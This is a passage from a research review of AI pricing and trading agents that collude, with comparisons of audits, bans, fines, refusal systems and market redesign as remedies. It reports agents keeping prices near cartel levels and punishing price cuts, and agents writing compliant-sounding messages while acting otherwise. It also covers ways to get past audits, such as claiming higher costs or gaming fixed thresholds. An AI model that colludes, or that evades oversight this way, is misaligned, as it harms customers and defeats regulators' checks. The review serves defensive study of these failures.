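| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Written ban on collusion and dividing markets | Market division averaging 3.1 out of 4 | No reliable improvement |

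The competitive price in the first three rows is 1.47. Garra's warning removed more than half of the overcharge under the profit prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Under the undercutting prompt, where there was no overcharge on average, the price rose slightly. With only seven runs of each kind, the change could be due to chance.

GPT-5-mini responded most strongly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. When the researchers instructed two patient agents to avoid collusion without explaining how, the average price over five runs fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it, almost to cost. With the demand in the earlier pricing table, each agent would earn about 2 per round, compared with 22 under competition.

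Such a ban protects customers but makes the agent almost worthless to its owner, who would have a strong reason to weaken or remove the sentence that imposes it. The agents had also priced badly before the ban. At 2.31, which is above the cartel price, each would earn only about 24. Customers paid over 50% more than they would have under competition, while the agents' profit rose only slightly.

The ban had a smaller effect when one of the GPT-5-mini agents could not see its rival's past prices. The agents' average price fell from 42 percent above the competitive level to 2 percent below it, close to what a rule writer would want. The ban's wording was the same, so its effect also depends on what the agents can see.

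Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave their agents a written constitution that forbade collusion and market division. They ran 90 simulations with it and 90 without it, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. The ban did not reliably change how the agents divided the market, but a system that enforced the rules with fines and suspensions did.

In the pricing experiment, one of these models had obeyed a ban almost to excess. The difference may come from the wording, the market, or the other models in the pooled result. Dividing a market may also be harder to recognise as collusion, because concentrating on the good a firm makes most cheaply is ordinary business advice, and competition itself leads to some specialisation.

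A ban can change what agents write more than what they do. One of Agrawal and colleagues' sellers, aware of the oversight, planned a message to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it replied that it would not. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes ReguSim, a study that separately recorded what trading agents wrote and which orders they attempted. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not necessarily place compliant orders. Agents' private reasoning is also not a reliable guide to whether they are colluding.

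A tester should therefore judge a ban by prices, quantities and profits. A sensible test is to run the agents with and without the ban, then repeat both runs with the profit targets that managers will actually set. If prices stay high, the ban has failed. If profits fall far below the competitive benchmark, the owner is unlikely to keep it.

### Little evidence from live markets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, and most of it concerns shops and factories rather than traders. Firms have begun to use language models in real pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. But these examples do not show whether the agents compete.

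*AI Agent Observability in Finance* found few studies of agents trading together in a live market, and none that recorded coordination across firms. Economists can measure whether traders buy and sell the same things at the same time, but none of the studies the paper reviewed had done this for agents trading live.

In Alpha Arena, a live experiment in the survey, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives, each with its own real-money account. Most lost money over a short season. The experiment compared the models' performance and reasoning but did not examine whether they coordinated. Testing for coordination would require the orders of several competing firms and a way to tell which orders came from agents.

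## Checking whether high profits come from collusion

Even a complete record of agents' orders in a live market might show only that the agents earned more than they would have by competing. Such profits do not prove collusion, because agents can also earn them by mistake.

### High profits without collusion

An agent may misread its market. Tran and Yu placed pairs of agents running Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in the Kyle market and varied only the size of the noise orders. When noise orders double in size, a given order moves the price half as much, so informed traders should double their own orders whether they compete or collude. The agents hardly changed theirs. The table shows each agent's order per unit of the asset's value, with a score from 0 (competition) to 1 (a cartel).

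| Noise, relative to the asset's value | Competitive order | Cartel order | Agents' order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.4 |

Testers would have reported ruinous competition if they had run only the first market and a cartel if they had run only the last, even though the agents followed nearly the same rule in both.

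An agent may also copy a number from its prompt. An even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, typically charged about 8.60 for a good that cost 1 to make. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, its median price fell to 1.55, and it opened at exactly 1.34 about half the time. A high reference price could hold prices up in the same way, even if no agent reacted to another.

Finally, an agent may have stopped trying better actions, like the Q-learners that gave up large orders after bad luck.

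### Forcing one agent to deviate

None of these mistakes involves a rival that punishes undercutting. Tran and Yu's audit therefore tests for that response directly:

1. Let the agents trade for a while, then copy the whole market, including each agent's history and notes.
2. In one copy, force one agent to deviate for a single round. It might cut its price by 10 percent or take whatever action earns the most in that round.
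3. Continue both copies with the same random draws, so that any difference between them comes from the forced move.
4. Measure how the rival responds and whether the deviating agent comes out ahead over the next several rounds.

In one example, two firms both charge 1.81, and the audit forces one of them to charge 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round but still charges 1.81 in the copy without the forced cut, it has fully matched the cut.

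Under the demand formula from the earlier pricing experiments, each firm earns 32.8 per round at a price of 1.81, and the cut raises the deviating firm's profit to 36.7. Suppose that firm then returns to 1.81 and the rival does the same one round later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut's effect on the deviating firm's total discounted profit depends on the rival's price in the round after the cut.

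| Rival's price in the next round | Gain during the cut | Change in the next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (no response) | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1.73 (partial response) | 3.9 | −4.0 | About 0 |
| 1.63 (full match) | 3.9 | −9.3 | −5.4 |

The partial response is what one would expect from a firm that maximizes only its current profit. When a rival cuts its price, such a firm's most profitable price falls too, here by about 43 percent of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response.

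Language models make step 3 harder because their output is partly random. When the researchers ran open models on their own servers and forced no deviation, the two copies gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls. With OpenAI's models, which they could reach only through the company's service, the figure was 23 to 45 percent. The randomness does not bias the comparison, but a tester needs more runs to distinguish a response from random variation.

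### Checking the audit itself

Tran and Yu added three kinds of comparison to guard against misreading the result.

- **Agents that cannot collude.** These trade alone or care only about the current round. If they score as high as the agents under test, the score is not evidence of collusion.
- **Changes of scale.** The tester multiplies all prices and costs by ten, or changes the amount of noise. Any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, keeps its score, so a score that moves points to a fixed rule.
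- **Agents known to punish.** If the audit misses these, it may miss others too.

In the last comparison, the audit easily caught Qwen3-8B sellers whose prompt told them to punish price cuts, and Qwen3-8B traders who could see each other's orders. But when the traders could see only the total flow of orders, noise often triggered their punishment, and the audit could not clearly detect their response to a real deviation. So when the audit finds no collusion, that is weaker evidence of its absence in markets where traders see only prices, as they usually do in finance.

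### Q-learners punish in pricing but hardly in trading

The price-setting Q-learners described earlier punished undercutting. Tran and Yu ran 600 trading markets in which noise varied as much as the asset's value. Q-learners reduced their orders by 86 percent of the distance from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when the researchers forced one to trade more, its rival did not react, and the deviating agent gained about 23 percent of a round's competitive profit. Agents that maximized only the current round's profit traded even less, although later punishment could not deter them. The restraint disappeared when the agents could also update their estimates for orders they had not placed. These results support Dou and colleagues' explanation that a learning bias reduces trading in noisy markets.

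The low-noise result is less favourable to their other explanation, that agents punish each other after large price movements. Tran and Yu found that after a deviation, the rival increased its order by 0.41 per unit of the asset's value, a response that was absent in agents that cared only about the current round. But the response was too weak to deter deviation, because the deviating agent still gained 0.57, about 1 percent of the 55.6 that a competing trader earns per round.

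Under the definition used here, restraint is not enforced if an agent can profit by abandoning it. But the gain from abandoning it was small, and Tran and Yu's agents learned faster from each result and chose from a wider range of orders than those in the original experiment. Their profits were 28 percent of the way to the cartel benchmark, compared with about 75 percent in the original. The new result shows that punishment between trading Q-learners depends on the set-up, but it does not show that Dou and colleagues were wrong about their own agents. Koulouris and Campajola also found effective punishment among deep-learning agents in a different trading task.

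### The same prices from different training

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. They varied the rival the model faced in training, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the main results for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Rival in training | What the agent learned | Price against its own copy | Effect of a 10 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
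| A copy of itself | A fixed markup over cost | 1.50 | No response, but a loss, because prices are already near the competitive level |
| One that copies the agent's last price | Not to undercut | 2.00 | No response, so the cut pays |
| One that often undercuts | To match its rival's last price | 2.00 in most runs | A full match, which makes the cut unprofitable in some runs |

The agents in the last two rows charged the same price and earned nearly the same profit, about 1.5 times the competitive level. Only the forced price cut showed a difference between them. The agents trained against a copying rival had learned to avoid price cuts because they expected punishment, but they would never punish a cut themselves, so a newcomer could have undercut them freely.

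The agents trained against a cheating rival enforced their high price in four of nine training runs, though only narrowly in two of them. In three other runs, the price stayed high, but an agent could profit by cutting its price 10 percent. In the remaining two, the copies undercut each other until the price fell to cost or below. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

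Even where enforcement worked, it was weak. Cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 percent lost money. The agent learned to match cuts because the cheating rival always went back to its high price, which made matching its last cut an easy way to win customers in the next round. Enforcement itself was never rewarded. Matching cuts protects a high price only when both agents do it, as could happen if two firms bought the same trained model.

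The rival would have stopped cheating for ten rounds if the agent had responded with a much lower price. This price war would have been profitable, but no language model learned to start one unaided. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried it 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 opportunities. When the researchers forced the model to start a price war in one answer out of ten, it learned to start them by itself, though mostly in situations like those where they had forced it. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience. So if agents don't punish cheating in a short training run, that is only weak evidence that they wouldn't in a longer one.

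### GPT-5.2 and other models without extra training

Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Tran and Yu gave it Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and ran eight sessions of 100 rounds. Its agents matched a forced 10 percent price cut almost exactly, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched only 37 percent of the cut.

They were much less successful at reaching a cartel. Only two of the eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. In another, prices settled so far above the cartel level that profits fell below the competitive level. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive profit, a difference that could be due to chance with only eight sessions.

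One of the two cartel-like sessions settled at 1.81, the price in the example above. The researchers reopened it and changed one sentence of the prompt so that only the current round's profit counted. The agent's notes still contained the plan to match price cuts, but it now matched only 40 percent of each cut, about as much as a firm that didn't consider punishment would.

The deviating firm lost about as much money with the changed prompt as with the original one, because its own later prices had also changed. A tester who checked only whether the price cut was profitable would have seen no difference between the two prompts. For this model, Tran and Yu relied on the size of the rival's response instead.

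None of the language models punished rivals in the trading market unless the prompt told them to, but some still traded as if they were in a cartel. When GPT-5.4-nano reasoned before answering, it placed orders about half the size it would have placed alone, which is roughly a cartel member's share when there is one rival. A cartel member would trade less with two rivals, but the model's orders stayed about the same size, so it was following a rule of thumb.

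### What the audit can miss

The audit forces a deviation for only one round. An agent that punishes only persistent undercutting, or only a very large cut, would pass the audit. The audit also requires a copy of the market. A firm can copy its own simulation, but nobody can copy a live exchange along with everyone trading on it. Tran and Yu suggest testing a deployed agent in a replica, or comparing deviations across similar markets, which would give less precise results.

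Tran and Yu also tested a limited range of models. The models they trained were small, and GPT-5.2 was the only commercial model they tested with a high level of reasoning. They tested no frontier models from other companies and no agents with tools. They warn against reading their results as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

### The dispute over genuine and spurious collusion

Economists were arguing about how to interpret Q-learners' high prices well before this audit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, attributed them to collusive strategies. In *Algorithmic collusion*, a 2023 article subtitled "Genuine or spurious?", the same four economists acknowledged that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, for example when agents have no memory and so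 cannot punish a rival for what it did in the last round. They examined how the amount and type of exploration determine whether algorithms learn to collude or only appear to.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel were more sceptical in *Artificial Collusion*. In 2022 they saw "no immediate reason for alarm". In the version published in 2026, they accept that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but only over periods too long to matter to a firm. They also doubt that such collusion is autonomous, partly because the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

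Tran and Yu's results partly support both sides. Their pricing agents did punish, so the collusion was genuine in that sense. But each session took 2.5 million rounds of training, which would take almost five years at one price change a minute, so the earlier doubts about learning from live trading apply here too.

When Tran and Yu made one Q-learner raise its price, its rival lowered its own, just as it did after a price cut. A human cartel would have no reason to punish a member for charging more. The agents seem to react to any departure from the pattern they have learned, which still makes undercutting unprofitable.

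### Measuring regret

An authority that cannot copy a market could look at a seller's records instead. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes testing whether a seller could have earned more by choosing different prices under the conditions it faced. The missed profit is called regret. In the earlier pricing example, a firm that charges the cartel price of 1.92 earns 33.8 but could have earned 41.2 by charging 1.66, so its regret is 7.4 per round. At the competitive price, its regret is zero.

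The definition of regret matters. Suppose a seller faces 50 quiet days and 50 busy ones, with these daily profits:

| Price | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 22 |
| 8 | 4 | 34 |
| 10 | 2 | 30 |

The seller charges 6 on quiet days and 10 on busy days, and earns 2,000. The best single price, 8 every day, would have earned only 1,900. But the seller would have earned 2,200 by charging 8 on busy days and still 6 on quiet days. "Calibrated" regret uses this stricter comparison, which considers a replacement for each price separately.

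*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows why a regulator needs the stricter version. In its example market, one seller manipulates the other's learning algorithm into charging high prices in a constant share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than under competition, yet neither could have gained much by switching to a single fixed price.

The original audit worked only if the seller's algorithm gave every price some chance of being chosen. A shop that never charges 3.00 because 2.99 looks cheaper would not have met this condition. For untried prices, the refined audit makes the worst assumption the data allow, and it passes the seller if the seller's regret is still low. The auditor still needs the sales at each price and the probability that the algorithm chose each price. If the algorithm learns slowly, the auditor can estimate those probabilities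 from how often it used each price over a short period.

A seller can pass this audit by appearing to have higher costs. Two firms that charge 1.81 with a true cost of 1 would look perfectly competitive to an auditor who accepted a cost of 1.39. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learners, which failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely but could pass when the range of costs the auditor accepted extended far beyond the true ones. In trading, the auditor's uncertainty would probably be about what the trader believed the asset was worth. A trader who held back could claim to have expected a smaller profit.

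High regret also does not show why the seller chose badly. An agent that misjudges its market can have as much regret as a member of an enforced cartel. The audit therefore suits a regulator that wants sellers to respond competitively, regardless of why they don't, but is less useful to a developer who has to decide what to fix.

### Several criteria in electricity markets

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) combines several tests in a simulated power grid with four generators, each run by a deep-learning agent. The agents saw only the resulting prices and their own results, not each other's bids. The researchers trained them in 18 versions of the market, then chose three with high prices that were suitable for closer testing.

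They asked three questions about each:

- If one generator starts maximising its immediate profit, do the others lower their bids, reduce its profit and later return to their old strategies?
- Does the behaviour change if the agents train with almost no memory and little concern for future profits?
- Can a generator gain by deviating at first, but end up worse off once all the generators compete in this way?

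Two of the three markets met all the criteria, although in one of them only two of the other three generators punished the one that deviated. In the remaining market, no generator punished the deviation, and the deviating generator kept its gain. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attributed the high prices there to market power. When power lines are full, customers may depend on a particular generator, which can then charge more without colluding with its rivals.

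On the second question, the researchers had expected short-sighted agents to bid lower, but these agents often bid about as high as before. The punishment, however, disappeared. The grid's limits therefore probably explained part of the high prices, even in the two markets that looked collusive. A tester who only retrained the agents and compared prices would have missed the loss of punishment.

These results do not show how common collusion is, because the researchers picked the markets that looked most suspicious. They also judged punishment by the general pattern of bids and profits, without a fixed threshold like Tran and Yu's. Their screening benchmark was stricter too, because it assumed that every generator bids exactly its cost, and so it counted prices raised by ordinary market power as above the competitive level.

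### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language-model agents write down reasons for their prices, which might offer a simpler test if those reasons can be trusted. Lee and Park (2026) examined how far they can be in *Faithful yet Collusive*. They ran nine models in the same pricing market and compared the factors that an agent said influenced its prices with the factors that statistically predicted them. The table shows some of the results with two sellers. The profit score uses the same scale as before, and a match of 1 means that the stated and actual factors agree perfectly.

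| Model | Profit score | Match between stated and actual factors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relation between profits and the accuracy of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama had almost the same match, but one earned nearly the full cartel profit and the other lost heavily.

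An auditor looking for deception could go wrong in two ways. GPT-5 charged high prices, but its reasoning was so accurate that the auditor would have little reason to investigate it. The Claude models openly described their intentions to cooperate, so someone who read those texts could have spotted the coordination, but a check for inconsistencies between words and actions would not have flagged it.

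Lee and Park call a model collusive if its profits are high, and they did not force any deviations. Their results therefore show that accurate reasoning can accompany high profits, but not that rivals sustained those profits by punishing deviations. Written threats also don't show that a model will retaliate. In Tran and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, but other models wrote about price wars and never started one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, below order logs, repeat tests and records from an exchange or broker.

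Responses to past prices can mislead in a similar way. Fish and colleagues treated it as a possible sign of punishment when GPT-4 agents charged less after a rival had done so. Tran and Yu found the same pattern, about twice as strong, in a model they told to care only about the current round. Prices can move together simply because each firm is adjusting to the other.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

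A tester can use reasoning, regret and past prices to choose which agents to examine, then use forced deviations and changes of scale to find the cause of their high profits.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The rival responds strongly to a forced cut, and the cut loses money | Enforcement | Hide rivals' past prices, or change the goal that makes agents protect later profits |
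| The rival does not respond, and the cut pays | Learning bias, or fear of punishment picked up in training | Retrain with more exploration, or against rivals that do not punish |
| The score changes with the currency or the amount of noise | A fixed rule or a copied number | Change the prompt or the model |
| Prices stay high because customers depend on one seller | Market power | Add suppliers or capacity, or limit that seller's price |

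More than one row can apply, as in the electricity markets. If traders respond only weakly to a deviation, as the low-noise traders did, further tests with larger and longer deviations are needed before anyone chooses a remedy.

The cause also affects who is likely to act. If an agent has misjudged its market, its owner could earn more by correcting it, so showing the owner the test results may be enough. If rivals punish every cut, no owner gains by changing its agent alone, so an exchange or regulator has to intervene.

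## Choosing what to add to the rules

When testing finds a loophole strategy, the developer can forbid it in the agent's code the same day. Only an exchange can change how orders are matched, and only an exchange or a regulator can fine a competitor for what its agent does.

### Another rule or a list of permitted actions

A specific rule works well when the harmful plan needs something software can count, as the single-agent corner does. Checking a combined limit on holdings and futures takes almost no computation per order. But the agent will search for its next-best plan, so the developer has to retrain and retest it after each new rule.

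A list of permitted actions also blocks any unforeseen plan that needs an action outside the list. For example, a flour miller's agent might be allowed only to buy grain futures up to the mill's expected needs, cancel them or take delivery. If the mill needs only a small part of the supply, its agent cannot corner the market. But the agent also cannot sell surplus grain after a poor month for flour, which is normal for a miller.

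*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites one measure of how much restrictions reduce agents' ability to complete tasks. A security system called CaMeL fixes an agent's steps in advance so that untrusted text cannot change them. Agents completed 84 percent of a set of test tasks without CaMeL, 77 percent with it, and 67 percent with a stricter version.

### A standard judged by a person or a model

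A standard such as "do not manipulate prices" covers every technique, but someone has to decide whether each case violates it. Agents apply such standards to themselves inconsistently, as the earlier experiments with bans on collusion showed.

A separate model can review the agent's requests instead. On Li and colleagues' simulated cryptocurrency exchange, such a reviewer blocked one agent's first five attempts to sell and then allowed the sixth.

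A person can follow a plan across days and markets, but can review only a few decisions. If an agent sends 9,600 orders a day and each takes two minutes to judge, reviewing one order in a hundred takes more than three hours. It probably makes more sense for a person to review the agent's total position, for instance whenever its holdings and futures together pass half of the supply. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests auditing groups of agents together, in case they coordinate to get round a safety filter, but does not test this.

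### How large a fine has to be

A fine leaves the agent free to act but can make the action a bad bet. The squeeze in the earlier example gains 1,840. Suppose the authorities detect and prove a share p of such squeezes, and each proven case costs the owner F in total, including any profit the owner has to return. The squeeze then loses money on average if:

p × F > 1,840

| Chance of detection and proof | Total loss above which the squeeze no longer pays |
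|---|---|
| 100% | 1,840 |
| 50% | 3,680 |
| 10% | 18,400 |
| 1% | 184,000 |

Taking back the profit therefore removes the incentive only if the authorities detect and prove every squeeze. If an exchange notices a third of squeezes and can prove half of those, p is one in six and the loss has to exceed 11,040.

Large fines don't deter an owner who cannot pay them. An owner with only 10,000 to lose can expect to gain from the squeeze unless p is above 18.4 percent. A limit that blocks the position in advance is a better remedy for such an owner.

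### Fines compared with a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in the two-good market described earlier, where pairs of language-model firms tended to specialise in one good each and leave the other good to their rival.

In the first condition, the firms had no rules about competition. In the second, their prompts contained the written ban described earlier and a warning that someone might monitor them. In the third, a separate program checked the firms' quantities for signs of coordination, such as both firms changing output in the same direction at once or one firm dominating a good. The program contained no language model and could not change the quantities the firms chose.

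The program began with a warning. If the signs continued, it fined the firm 35 percent of a round's profit, then 75 percent and then 100 percent, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm for several rounds. Before each round, each firm read its current status and how to regain good standing.

These fines are large compared with the gain from collusion. In this market, a firm would earn 1,800 a round in a perfect cartel and 1,444 under competition, so it would gain 356 by colluding. The first fine would take 630 of the cartel profit, which removes the gain if the program detects at least 57 percent of collusive rounds. The largest fine would take all 1,800, so the program would need to detect only 20 percent.

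Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of three models. The market division score is the same measure as before, with a maximum of 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for market division | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored "strong" or "severe" | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs scored "severe" | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' joint profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

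Sanctions lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules and by 1.20 compared with the ban. Both effects are large (1.28 and 1.21 standard deviations), and the score fell in all six pairings. The ban lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

Although the firms had read about the fines, the program still took action in 81 of the 90 runs, and its first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times. An exchange that copied this system would have to expect constant enforcement work.

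It is less clear whether customers gained. The program punished the same specialisation that the score measures, and it sent firms notices advising them to make both goods. Without rules, the firms' joint profit was about what two competing firms would earn in 28 rounds, but the study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate lasted 50. Unless their own runs were much shorter, the firms earned less than competing firms would have, even when there were no rules, probably because they produced too much. Fines may account for part of the further fall in profit under sanctions. The researchers also warn that firms could learn to game the program's fixed thresholds.

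### Refusing harmful actions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared sanctions with a system that blocks harmful actions before they take effect. They simulated a town where ten agents worked, talked and voted, and could also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Every agent ran a version of Grok, because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier, similar simulation. All three researchers helped design the rule system they tested, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported all 79 runs.

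The table shows the main conditions. Runs lasted three simulated days in the first two studies and two simulated days in the other two.

| Study | Condition | Runs | Crimes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No enforcement | 3 | 37 |
| 1 | Signed record of every action, no enforcement | 3 | 26 |
| 1 | All crimes refused | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | No enforcement | 5 | 191 |
| 2 | Sanctions, uncertain proof | 5 | 267 |
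| 2 | Sanctions, certain proof | 5 | 260 |
| 2 | All crimes refused | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Sanctions, uncertain proof, easier reporting | 5 | 154 |
| 3 | Sanctions, certain proof, easier reporting | 5 | 118 |
| 4 | Refusal by an honest central operator | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Refusal by a cheating central operator | 5 | 71 |
| 4 | Refusal by several organisations, one of them cheating | 5 | 0 |

Refusal worked regardless of what the agents wanted, although some kept trying. In other runs of the first study, the system allowed a limited number of each crime. The agents never exceeded a limit, but in one run they reached the limit on intimidation and moved on to punching, much as a trading agent turns to its next-best plan.

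Sanctions did much worse. In the second study, agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there. In the third study, they could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of all crimes. With the signed record, 92 percent of these reports were proved, compared with 42 percent without it. But agents still typically committed their next crime only one simulated hour after a sanction.

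The size of the penalty partly explains this. An agent gained 80 points of influence from intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points if proof was certain and 34 if it was not. The penalty would have had to be about 240 points in the first case and 500 in the second to cancel the gain.

A larger penalty might not have been enough, however. One agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes in the third study. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. By contrast, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told their firms to maximise profit, so a fine worked against the firms' goal. Fines are therefore more promising for trading agents than the results from the town suggest, as long as the agent counts a fine as a loss.

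The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations. When one organisation ran all the checks and cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations had to approve each action. Hyland-Wood and colleagues scripted the cheating, so the study does not show how often an operator would cheat. But the result is a reason for an exchange to repeat any check that a trading firm runs on its own agent.

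The rules could cover only what a program can determine from the record, such as which action an agent requested and how often it had requested it before. They could not stop an agent from insulting or misleading others, or from agreeing with some agents to act against another, because agents were allowed to talk. The researchers did not measure these harms, or what honest agents lose when a rule removes some of their options. An exchange could similarly refuse orders above a limit, but that would not stop a misleading post about a share.

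### Changing the market

In a periodic batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short time, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at one price. If the exchange keeps the orders secret until then, false orders cannot mislead anyone. Coscia would have had nothing to gain from his large sell orders, and if he had left them in until the auction, he might have had to sell. The drawbacks are a short delay and less information for honest traders. Batch auctions would not prevent a corner, and bidders in the spectrum auctions described earlier threatened one another between rounds, which work much like batches.

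A model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* helps to estimate how much an exchange could achieve by hiding bidders' names. Suppose a rival notices undercutting with probability ρ, and all later profit from sharing ends once it does. In the two-agent corner, undercutting gains 960 once, and each later round of sharing is worth 920. Sharing then holds if the discount factor δ is high enough:

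δ ≥ 960 / (960 + 920ρ)

| Chance that the rival notices | Lowest discount factor at which sharing holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

Agents with a discount factor of 0.95, which many experiments use, could keep sharing unless the chance of noticing a deviation fell below about 5.5 percent. Hiding names is unlikely to lower the chance that far if two traders own most of the supply, because each can guess who the other is. Which information remains public may also matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) cites earlier theoretical work on tacit collusion among bidders who see only who won.

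An exchange can also protect a seller that undercuts its rivals. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tested a mechanism in which an operator collects temporary commitments from buyers and offers them to sellers willing to accept a low enough price. A seller that undercuts keeps some of these customers even while its rivals punish it. After the agents retrained with this mechanism, their average price fell from 1.65 to 1.56, closing about 47 percent of the gap to the competitive price.

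Such changes can help some customers while harming others. *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where ten learning dealers quoted prices to buy and sell. Customers pay for trading through the gap between the two prices. The gap may be wide because dealers are competing less than they could or because the asset is risky to hold.

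The simulated exchange used past prices to judge when risk was low. At those times, it announced that it would favour the best quotes and sent more orders to the dealers who offered them. A dealer that undercut nine rivals by three ticks (a tick is the smallest step in price) then received about half of the orders instead of a tenth.

Wu and colleagues let the dealers relearn under this rule, and separately under a rule that favoured the best quotes equally strongly but at random times. Compared with random timing, this rule's timing lowered the cost of trading in low-risk periods in all 20 groups of dealers, but by only 0.04 ticks on average. Customers in high-risk periods paid more. The timing was worthwhile only for an exchange that weighted costs in low-risk periods more than 1.38 times as heavily as costs in high-risk ones.

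### Different models and learning methods

If similar agents coordinate most easily, using different ones might keep prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired a language-model agent with a pretrained Q-learner. Prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above it if the Q-learner kept learning, compared with 22 percent for two identical language-model agents. Differences in goals reduced this markup by a smaller proportion for GPT-5-mini, from 57 percent with two patient agents to 36 percent when one agent's only goal was immediate profit.

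Mixing language models from different companies has a less reliable effect. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market without rules, market division scores averaged 3.22 for mixed pairs and 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets in which four sellers used cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The table compares each mixture of these models with the average of markets in which all four sellers used the same one. As before, a profit score of 0 means competition and 1 means a cartel. The competitive price was 1.33 and the cartel price was 2.05.

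| Models in the market | Profit score, mixed | Profit score, separate | Price, mixed | Price, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
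| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Lee concludes from the profits that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion, and that adding Gemini can increase it. Only the market with all four models was significantly less profitable, and that result is no longer significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

The prices are more encouraging for customers, since no mixture was more expensive than the average of its separate markets. The two measures differ because sellers in some single-model markets charged even more than a cartel would, which hurts customers without helping the sellers. Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 in four of 20 runs, and GPT sellers drifted to about 3 in 14 of 20.

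Diversity is hard to turn into a rule because no firm chooses its rivals' models, and each firm has its own reasons for choosing a model. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most. Gemini sellers did the most to keep prices high but earned less than both DeepSeek and Claude sellers. If many firms prefer the most profitable model, the market may end up with copies of it.

Different models may still react similarly if they all see the same information. For prediction markets where agents follow one another's early trades, Lee, Bu and colleagues suggest that the market operator reward agents for using different information, or publish total positions only after a delay.

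### Which remedies address which failures

The table counts a remedy as tested if someone measured results with and without it, in a simulation or a real market.

| Failure | Tested remedies | Remedies only argued for |
|---|---|---|
| One agent corners the supply | None, though a combined limit on holdings and futures works on paper | Fines that exceed the expected gain; human review of large positions |
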